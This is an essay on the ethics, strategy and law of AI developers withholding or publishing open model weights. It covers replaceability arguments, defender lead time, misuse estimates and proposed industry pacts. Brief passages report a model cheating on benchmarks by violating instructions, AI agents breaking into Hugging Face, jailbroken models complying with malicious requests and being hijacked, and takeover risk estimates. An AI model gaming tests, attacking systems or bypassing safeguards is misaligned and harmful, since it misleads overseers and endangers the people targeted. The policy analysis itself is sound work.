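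A model's size also affects who can misuse it. The largest open models need so much computing power that Tse and colleagues think most misuse of them will come from well-resourced actors. If a developer publishes an equally able model that runs on a single cheap machine, many more people can misuse it. The claim that another release adds nothing is therefore strongest when the two models match in ability, cost and ease of modification for the particular misuse people fear.

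### Someone will publish one soon

A developer whose model is ahead of every published one can't use that argument, but it can still say that its lead is short. A May 2026 memo reprinted in A Letter Day's *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (2026) calls open-source AI "overdetermined" and predicts that it will spread whatever the closed laboratories do. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

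Suppose eight other developers each have a 20 per cent chance of publishing a comparable model within a year, and that they decide independently. The chance that all eight hold back is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Even if a ninth developer withholds its own model, there is therefore about an 83 per cent chance that such weights will be on the internet within the year.

The next table gives the chance that nobody else publishes within the year, for different numbers of rivals and different chances that each publishes.

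| Other capable developers | 10% chance each | 20% chance each | 40% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 66% | 41% | 13% |
| 8 | 43% | 17% | 2% |

If a developer has two rivals, probably neither will publish its weights unless each is quite likely to. With eight rivals, at least one usually will. But this calculation treats the rivals' choices as fixed and independent of each other, and it leaves out the months before anyone publishes.

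The ninth developer's decision may change what its rivals do. If its withholding lowered each rival's chance of publishing from 20 to 10 per cent, the weights would stay private for the year in 43 per cent of cases instead of 17. But withholding could also make rivals more likely to publish, because the first company to publish a strong model may win users whom nobody else is serving. If this raised each rival's chance to 30 per cent, the weights would stay private in only 6 per cent of cases.

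The rivals' choices may also be linked, for example by one government's decision. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* describes a Chinese government that embraces open models but gives equal weight to security and control, and has not resolved the tension. Suppose five of the eight rivals are Chinese, and Beijing has a 20 per cent chance of letting them all publish and an 80 per cent chance of stopping them all. Each developer still has a 20 per cent chance of publishing, but the chance that none of the eight does rises from 17 to 41 per cent.

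Developers also don't always publish as soon as they can. Z.ai chose to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the guide that Z.ai helped to write.

Timing makes the largest difference to the calculation. If rivals' chances of publishing are constant over time, there is a 64 per cent chance that no rival has published after three months and a 41 per cent chance after six. The average wait before one does is a little under seven months. If a published model does harm at a steady rate, withholding prevents about 47 per cent of the harm it would have done in the first year, even though the weights have only a 17 per cent chance of staying private all year. The value of the delay depends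 on how defenders use it.

If someone else is likely to publish a comparable model, most of the good that a developer's own release would do will also happen anyway, a little later. When the harms and benefits shrink in the same proportion, the decision matters less, but a release that would do more harm than good on its own still does. To justify publishing, a developer has to point to something that the rival's release would not provide.

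### Whose weights the world builds on

One candidate is who supplies the weights. If the world is going to build on open weights, many Americans would prefer them to come from the United States. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority, and warns that it will otherwise cede the global ecosystem to China. In an interview with Lawfare, Ben Brooks raised the possibility that China could use open models to make other countries dependent on its industry, and asked what would happen if those models had hidden vulnerabilities.

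American officials have taken up the argument. A White House official told Reuters in November that the Trump administration strongly supports open-weight models, and the administration has told leading developers that it will not put such models through its voluntary safety tests. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models and give American open-weight developers more computing resources. They presented this as a national security imperative, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

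There is strong evidence that Chinese models have become popular. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that they accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. In early December, Chinese laboratories supplied about three-quarters of the text that models processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to many models. But UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) also relayed an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which gave American models 81 per cent of app downloads in the third quarter. Chinese models are ahead among developers who choose and adapt their own model, but not among ordinary users.

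There is also evidence that the supplier matters for safety. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation by a US government testing centre, in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek were also, on average, 12 times more likely to be hijacked when attacked. OpenAI's open gpt-oss model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness was not the cause.

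These findings matter more to honest users than to misusers. A hospital is safer if it builds on a model that better resists hijacking. A criminal can keep using the DeepSeek model, or strip the refusals out of the American one, so a safer alternative does little to reduce deliberate misuse. The findings are a good reason to publish a secure model of moderate ability, but a weak reason to publish one that would give misusers help they can't already get.

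A Manhattan Institute proposal runs into this difficulty. It would protect the leading laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, provided they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. Those models would need to be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The institute believes that a zone where models meet both requirements exists, "even if it is narrow". That zone might disappear if Chinese developers published a model above the danger threshold, because matching it would mean crossing the threshold too.

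Withholding weights can directly hinder defenders against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers instead. A closed developer could also meet this need by giving vetted defenders access with fewer restrictions.

The argument about Chinese competition can also weaken the claim that someone else will publish anyway. The R Street Institute reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, and thinks this would make American open weights even more necessary. But if China stopped publishing, an American release would no longer duplicate a Chinese one, and could be the first to make a dangerous capability available to everyone.

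### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have long debated whether an act can be wrong if the same harm would have happened without it. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover describes a scientist considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody developed them, but reasons that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. People now call this the replaceability argument.

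In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. George learns that the other candidate would pursue the work with more zeal. If only results count, George should accept, because he would slow the research down. A careful AI company reasons the same way when it publishes weights so that users do not turn to a careless one. Williams objects that this reasoning overlooks George's integrity, since each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond our responsibility for what others do.

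Someone who judges acts by their results will find that reply unsatisfying, because George's refusal helps no victim. Glover took results seriously but questioned whether the act really makes no difference. The replacement may be less certain to step in, slower or less able than the person assumes, and a refusal can influence other people. For model weights, whether withholding makes a difference again depends on the probabilities and delays in the calculation above.

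Derek Parfit's reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) applies even when an individual act makes no difference. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them both, nobody would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He assigns responsibility to the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

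Parfit's test assigns responsibility for a harm to the smallest group that could have prevented it. If two developers publish comparable weights on the same day and a criminal uses one of them, the test holds both responsible. If one developer published only because its rival already had, the rival alone is responsible, because neither model would have been public had the rival withheld. A developer that would have published regardless still shares responsibility. Outsiders can rarely tell these two kinds of developer apart, since both will cite the rival's release to justify their own.

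Another reply comes from Christopher Kutz, who argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part in the project that causes it, however little difference each of them makes. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew's absence would have saved the city. The argument applies less clearly to open weights, because the bomber crews shared an aim, while a company that publishes a model for researchers and businesses does not share the aims of a stranger who misuses it. The company's fault, if any, is closer to recklessness, which depends partly on how much the release added to the danger.

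In a stag hunt, the replaceability argument can also be self-fulfilling. If each of nine developers publishes its weights because it expects one of the others to do so, all nine predictions will be correct.

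## The view that one developer's restraint still helps

A developer that expects rivals to publish a comparable model can still have good reasons to withhold its own. The rival's weights may arrive months later and may give misusers less help. In that case withholding still has some value, and how much depends on how the two models differ and on what people do with the extra time.

### Time for defenders

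Anthropic tried to use such a delay when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It expected other companies to build models that could attack software autonomously, so it gave access to about 50 partners, including makers of software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

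Within about five months, anyone could download something similar. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 also has a strong ability to write complete exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) without human help.

A common objection is that a delay is worthless if nobody uses it. Anthropic's partners used theirs to find flaws, but users are protected only after someone writes a fix and they install it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The project was only in its second month, though, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Companies repairing their own code were faster, patching over 2,100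 vulnerabilities in three weeks with another Claude model.

A delay is worth more if defenders start work before the attacks do. Suppose misusers do harm at a steady rate h from the date they get a capability, S, until the date defenders bring it under control, E. The total harm is:

harm = h × (E − S)

If E stays the same, perhaps because a better defence is already on its way, delaying S by d months prevents h × d of harm. If defenders wait for the first attacks, E is delayed by d months too, and the same harm happens later. Defenders who use the time well can also lower h. Fixing 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month leaves 59 per cent after five months, while fixing 2 per cent each month leaves 90 per cent.

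Project Glasswing is limited evidence for withholding weights, because Anthropic also restricted access to the hosted model. A developer that keeps its weights private but sells access to everyone gives defenders no head start, although it can monitor how customers use the model. Vidoc and Aisle also got comparable results from older open models, so some skilled attackers may not have needed to wait for GLM-5.3.

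### Amodei's reply to the open letter

Delaying a release helps least against threats that take the longest to defend against. Dario Amodei raised this problem on 27 July in a post, published by Anthropic, that answered the open-weights letter. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and distributed COVID vaccines.

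Contrary to the letter, Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He also disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He wants developers to settle these questions by testing models before release.

He does not propose banning open weights, and writes that Anthropic "has never advocated" for a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also sees little use in barring American businesses from using Chinese open models, since the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That restriction would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his goal.

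Amodei supports three other measures:

- Governments should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
- They should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing.

He thinks testing would work only if it were global, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too. So he does not claim that one company's restraint is enough. Export controls and action against distillation could make restraint more valuable by lengthening the time before a rival catches up.

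Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails its tests. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls Amodei's wording ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If a failed test blocked publication, the rule would effectively ban open models above a threshold, even though Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category.

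### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (June 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or similar weapons. He estimates that if developers published the weights of such models, about 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation than if nobody published them and closed models had good safeguards.

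Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent. An extra 0.1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 expected deaths would require an extra chance of about 0.33 per cent, or some possibility of deadlier pandemics.

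Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. A commenter, Vasco Grilo, worked out that epidemics and pandemics since 1900 imply about 2.4 million deaths a year at today's population, so Greenblatt's figure would add about 4 per cent. Grilo had little idea whether that increase was too high or too low.

Even so, Greenblatt thinks the benefits of open models at this level probably outweigh the deaths. Researchers outside AI companies could modify the models freely and study their internals, which would help them learn to keep later systems under control. Open models would also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, open models would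 need to reduce the expected deaths by only about 0.006 per cent to offset 100,000 deaths.

He accepts that open models might also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. If releasing a model raised the risk of takeover on balance by that same tiny fraction, the true harm would be about twice his estimate. He also says the benefits of release would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

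Greenblatt would not campaign for such releases, or against them on the grounds that they do net harm. But he describes publishing a model likely to be above this level as "a unilateral and aggressive action", unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision. He expects release to become a mistake once models can greatly speed up AI research, or survive and copy themselves without human help.

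His estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year is the difference between having any such models publicly available and having none, so a developer can't claim to save that many people by withholding one model that a rival will soon match. If its restraint delayed the danger by six months, and better defences still arrived on the original date, it would prevent about 50,000 expected deaths. Outside researchers would also lose six months of work with the model.

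Defences could improve quickly in this case. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of synthetic DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. This partly answers Amodei's worry that biological defence takes years, but only if governments and DNA suppliers act during the delay.

### A six-month lead

Alexander is more relaxed about open weights because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, and he expects this to continue. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If closed developers learned how while open models remained dangerous, the trustworthy closed models would have about six months to warn people and plan a response. He also notes that people who download a strong model can use it but lack the computing power to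 become a leading laboratory.

The lead over open models exists because the leading developers withhold their weights. If one of them published its best model, the lead would shrink or disappear that day. Restraint matters most for the developers in front, because a developer whose model is no better than existing open ones adds nothing to the lead by withholding it. The lead may be shorter than six months for some dangers, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a range for cyber abilities that starts at four months.

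Alexander's argument about the lead concerns AI takeover. For human misuse, he expects the first minor attack to prompt a government crackdown. He thinks people hate preparing for disasters but respond strongly after the first small one, and that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small one might not come in time to serve as a warning.

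If he is right that people don't prepare, a six-month delay helps much less against misuse than against takeover. In the formula above, E moves back along with S if defenders wait for an attack. Project Glasswing is evidence that software companies, at least, will start earlier if someone gives them the tools.

### What a rival's model may lack

Two models with equal scores may give a misuser very different amounts of help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 on two cyber benchmarks. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop the exploits an attacker needs to use those vulnerabilities.

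A model may also get a high score by breaking the test's rules. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model violated instructions, though it also succeeded at multi-stage attacks in separate evaluations. If a published model's score overstates its ability, a developer would add to the danger by publishing a model that earned the same score within the rules.

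A rival's model can also be more dangerous than general benchmarks suggest. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models in cyber ability than in overall ability, so a developer that relied on general benchmarks to show that GLM-5.2 was less dangerous would have been wrong.

Withholding also leaves misusers with fewer strong models to adapt. GLM-5.3 shows how much adaptation can achieve. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as attributing all the model's gains to further training of GLM-5.2's base model. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another well-equipped group could have attempted the same training.

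Even when a good open base model is already available, releasing another can add risk, because base models differ in what they have learned. Greenblatt suggests that developers could remove dangerous virology material from the data they use to train open models. Terrorists could train a model on such material afterwards, but he guesses that filtering might still cut the risk by half or two-thirds. If every published model had gone through this filtering, a developer that published an unfiltered one of equal general ability would undo much of the benefit.

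A model's size also limits who can run it privately. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that running GLM-5.3 privately takes a lot of computing power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory, roughly forty times what a 24-gigabyte graphics card holds. A small criminal group could rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model, but the host might notice the misuse and stop it. This protection weakens as hardware gets cheaper and small models improve.

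### Watching users and setting an example

A developer that keeps its weights private can also catch people misusing its model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

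In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that attackers' use of AI agents was limited for about nine months partly because using closed models risked revealing their methods and targets. He argues that GLM-5.2 freed them from this risk because it was the first open model widely accepted as capable of long, independent tasks. On his account, restraint by closed developers protected the public until one capable open model appeared, and afterward protected it only from attacks that needed a stronger model.

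Close supervision hinders defenders. By May, Anthropic had begun a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals, but vetted access helps only those who get it before they need it. Closed models still refused Hugging Face's requests during the July attack.

A developer also has a moral reason not to be the one whose model someone uses to do harm, as in Williams's example of George the chemist. George's refusal would help no victim, but a developer that can report a suspected bioterrorist may also save people.

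A developer may also influence others by holding back. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported a similar policy at DeepSeek in December. These decisions don't by themselves show that either company was following a rival's example. Regulators can also learn from restraint, since Project Glasswing gave them a working example of a release restricted to about 50 organisations.

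Greenblatt doubts the value of opposing early releases to set a precedent, because it means large political fights for an uncertain gain. Alexander also thinks such a campaign would use up goodwill and fail. Their doubts apply mainly to activists trying to stop other people's releases, since a developer that withholds its own model does not need to win such a fight.

### Influence and commercial motives

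Restraint can give more influence to less cautious developers. The Manhattan Institute blames the popularity of Chinese models partly on American companies, which publish open models too irregularly for anyone to plan around them. It adds that leading American laboratories keep even their older models private, in part because they fear distillation.

A cautious developer can avoid some of this loss by publishing its smaller models, as Alibaba did, and withholding only those above its threshold. Users who want the strongest open weights will still go to whichever company offers them. The better a rival's open model is, the more influence a developer loses by withholding its own, and the less misuse it prevents. The case for restraint is therefore strongest when a developer is well ahead of every published model.

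A company can also present a commercial decision as caution. Ahmed points out that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it criticised GLM-5.3. Withholding weights keeps them from people who would misuse them, whatever the company's motive. But the motive affects how long the restraint will last, because a company that withholds weights for profit may publish them when that becomes more profitable.

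One test of whether a developer is really worried is whether its caution costs it revenue. A closed developer loses little by keeping weights private, because it can still sell access. Anthropic gave up customers for a time by keeping Mythos Preview off general sale, which is better evidence that it was worried. Outside testing also helps, and Fasano and colleagues could cite CAISI's separate finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

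Anthropic has itself argued that restricting one model is pointless when others are available. When the US government restricted two of its models in June, Anthropic said the capability in question was widely available elsewhere, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web observed that signatories of the July letter were making the same case for open weights. The cases differ because OpenAI could monitor people using GPT-5.5, while nobody can monitor a downloaded model. But Anthropic made its argument when the restriction was hurting its own business, and its rivals can fairly ask whether it would accept the same reasoning from them.

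## The view that developers should agree to withhold together

A developer that withholds its weights alone can lose users to rivals that publish theirs, and any one of those rivals can defeat the purpose of withholding. Developers could avoid much of both problems by promising to withhold together. If the situation is a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to withhold as long as the others do, a promise that outsiders can check may be enough. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by publishing whatever the others do, they also need a heavy penalty for breaking the promise.

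### What the agreement would have to settle

Members of a pact would have to define which models it covers. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies limited their promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than their own best model at the time. Suppose company A's best model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability and company B's scores 40. Under that rule, a new model scoring 55 would be covered if B built it but not if A did, although it would give a misuser the same help either way. A pact on weights would need one fixed threshold for all members.

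The agreement would also need a shared test. A model that fails a dangerous task after a day of fine-tuning may manage it after a month, so members would have to agree how much time, money and skill the testers spend on removing safeguards and drawing out abilities.

Someone then has to judge the results. The Centre for Future Generations points out that after OpenAI tested gpt-oss for harmful uses, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. If each member judged its own models, the member with the most optimistic reading of the shared threshold would still decide whether weights were released. If members voted instead, they would have a conflict of interest because they would be judging a competitor's product. An outside tester with equal access to every model avoids that conflict.

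A member would also give the tester notice, perhaps 60 days, before publishing any model near the threshold. The tester could use that time to check the model, and software makers could start fixing the flaws it finds. Rivals should not receive the notice, because they would learn each other's commercial plans.

Breach is the hardest problem for such an agreement, because nobody can recall published weights. If the other members retaliate by publishing their own models, the punishment harms the public. Members could instead each deposit money in advance and lose it if they publish. Like the fine in the opening section, the deposit must exceed what a developer gains by breaking its promise. The threat of expulsion from shared work on threats would further deter breaches.

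Finally, the members have to decide when the promise ends. Companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A pact on weights also needs to end separately for each capability level. Once a comparable model is public, members have less reason to withhold at that level, but they should stay bound at higher ones. Otherwise, an outsider's release of a modest model could free every member to publish its strongest one.

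### Joining only if others join

A developer that signs first risks being bound while its rivals can still release their weights. A minimum-participation clause removes that risk, because the agreement takes effect only when enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption of those chemicals.

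In the stag hunt from the opening section, a developer that withholds while its rival publishes gets 0. If it signs a pact that binds only once both have signed, and the rival refuses, it can still publish and get 2. If the rival signs too, both get 4. Signing can't leave the developer worse off, so it no longer has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will withhold.

Both developers in the prisoner's dilemma would also sign an agreement with a minimum-participation clause, since they get 3 each if both withhold and 1 each if both publish. But either could then get 4 by publishing while the other withholds, so they still need the deposit to keep them from publishing.

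Deciding whose signatures the pact should require is difficult. If it requires every capable developer to sign, a single holdout can stop it from taking effect or demand concessions for signing. If it requires only four of seven developers, it may take effect without the three most likely to publish.

Companies can also make commitments without a common document, each announcing that it will withhold models above a certain level as long as named rivals do the same. This is quicker to arrange, but each company judges for itself whether the others have kept their word, and a single disputed release could end every promise at once. Some companies' safety rules already let them relax their own safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model.

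### How long a pact among the leaders lasts

Suppose the five leading developers sign a pact to withhold their weights and keep it perfectly. They reach the threshold on 1 January. The best developer outside the pact is seven months behind and publishes its weights as soon as it catches up, so anyone can download a comparable model on 1 August, even if the five keep withholding theirs. The pact has delayed public access by seven months, or by eight if the outside developer spends another month on safety tests.

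The table extends the example to three outsiders, E, F and G, which are 7, 9 and 14 months behind the leaders.

| Outsiders that join the pact | First to publish | Months the pact buys |
|---|---|---|
| None | E | 7 |
| F only | E | 7 |
| E only | F | 9 |
| E and F | G | 14 |

F's signature does not delay release unless E signs too, because E will publish two months before F could. A sensible clause would therefore bind F only once E had joined. Recruiting one holdout may not seem worth a long negotiation, even when recruiting two would make the pact last twice as long.

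Slower work by the leaders doesn't by itself delay release. If the five took three months longer to reach the threshold, they would get there on 1 April, and E would still publish on 1 August. E would publish later only if it depended on the leaders' progress, for instance because it trained on the outputs of their hosted models.

The capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, has been shrinking. For cyber tasks it was six to ten months in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute, and is now four to seven. If the trend continues, a pact that includes only the closed developers will gain less time at each new threshold, though still some.

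The pact would also deserve no credit when developers would have withheld their weights anyway. If each of the five leaders has a 10 per cent chance of publishing within the seven months, and they decide independently, the chance that none publishes is 59 per cent. The pact raises that to 100 per cent. If each has only a 1 per cent chance, because it makes its money from a closed model, the chance that none publishes is already 95 per cent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their best models closed today, so their signatures would change little. Signatures from companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Amazon matter most, because these companies publish strong weights and would have to give up more.

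### What developers have promised so far

The closest thing to a shared rule is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Publishing weights is a way of deploying a model, so this promise covers it, though the commitments refer directly to weights only in a promise to protect unreleased ones from theft. But each company chooses and applies its own thresholds, and faces no penalty for breaking them.

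By late 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Companies did not always publish the assessments that went with them. Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own framework. Z.ai and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not.

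DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the seventeen signatories of a Chinese set of AI Safety Commitments, which an industry alliance published in December 2024. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. They did not agree on a level of capability above which they would withhold weights.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023, shortly after the first White House AI commitments, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They could also use this arrangement to compare tests before a release, but the forum doesn't commit them to withhold anything and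 has no Chinese members.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as two pages long. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
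- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers restricts publishing weights, so a company could satisfy its auditor and still release the weights of a dangerous model. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices". They could use those meetings to set a threshold for withholding weights. For now, there is no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

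The accord also has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), although Trump called it "morally binding". Amazon, which published the strongest American open weights two months later, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Participation was easier to arrange in July 2023, when, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), seven American companies included most of those able to build the most advanced systems.

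OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been discussing safety directly with one another since the summer. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* describes the talks as cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow or halt development. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules on 30 November and pointed to their own companies' voluntary pauses.

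### How DNA companies agreed to screen orders

Five companies that make DNA to order founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a shared standard for screening orders. A customer could use synthetic DNA to build a dangerous virus, but a company that screens its orders has to pay for staff and delays its customers, who can go to a less careful competitor. Members compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens, check who the customer is, and refer suspicious orders to an expert. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

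The remaining fifth is an obvious gap. The shared protocol also long exempted DNA shorter than 200 letters, which a skilled customer can join into longer pieces. Laboratories can now also buy benchtop machines that make short DNA. In 2023, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped the order. The screening itself must have been weak for so many to fail, so recruiting the remaining companies would not have been enough.

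Several pressures pushed companies towards the standard. Before the consortium formed, two of its future founders proposed a cheaper, fully automated check, while a rival group led by German companies insisted on human review. After public criticism of the automated check, the consortium adopted human review as well. The consortium itself could not punish companies that never joined.

Government money had more reach. Under a 2024 American policy, federally funded scientists were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened their orders. This gave non-members a commercial reason to screen, though no law directly required it. In May 2025, days after the policy was due to take effect, an executive order told officials to revise or replace it.

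The consortium's example suggests that competitors can write and run a shared test. It gives much less reason to think a weights pact could work despite holdouts, because partial coverage works better for DNA than for weights. Someone whom consortium members refuse must find a company that doesn't screen and place an order that might still attract notice. A single developer outside a weights pact can supply every misuser in the world without ever learning who they are. Developers that withhold also give up a whole product, whereas DNA companies lose only a few suspicious orders.

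### Why a joint promise may be illegal

An agreement among developers not to publish weights could break American antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing not to offer a product. The DNA companies, by contrast, agreed on how to check customers and kept selling.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means judges condemn them without considering any justification. Judges assess others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow AI development could count as a limit on output. If a court found the pact illegal per se, a safety argument probably wouldn't save it.

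Engineers' national society made a similar safety argument when it barred members from competing on price, claiming that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Closed developers would also face the problem that free weights compete with the access they sell, so a plaintiff could argue that safety was a pretext for getting rid of a free alternative. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. A lawsuit over alleged coordination to slow AI progress is already under way, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

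Conditional commitments may not avoid the problem. Competitors can lawfully make the same choice independently, but if one announces that it will withhold as long as its rivals do, and the rivals promise the same in reply, a judge could treat the exchange as an agreement.

Sharing evidence carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to withhold. The American competition authorities said in 2014 that companies could exchange technical information about cyber threats if they did it properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model but adds that it may not cover coordination over release timing or the pace of development. Developers could therefore probably pool their test results as long as each decided for itself whether to release its model. Pooling results would correct many honest mistakes about a release.

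AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. A separate law treats registered joint research projects more leniently, but it excludes most agreements that restrict how members distribute their own products.

### What the companies have asked for

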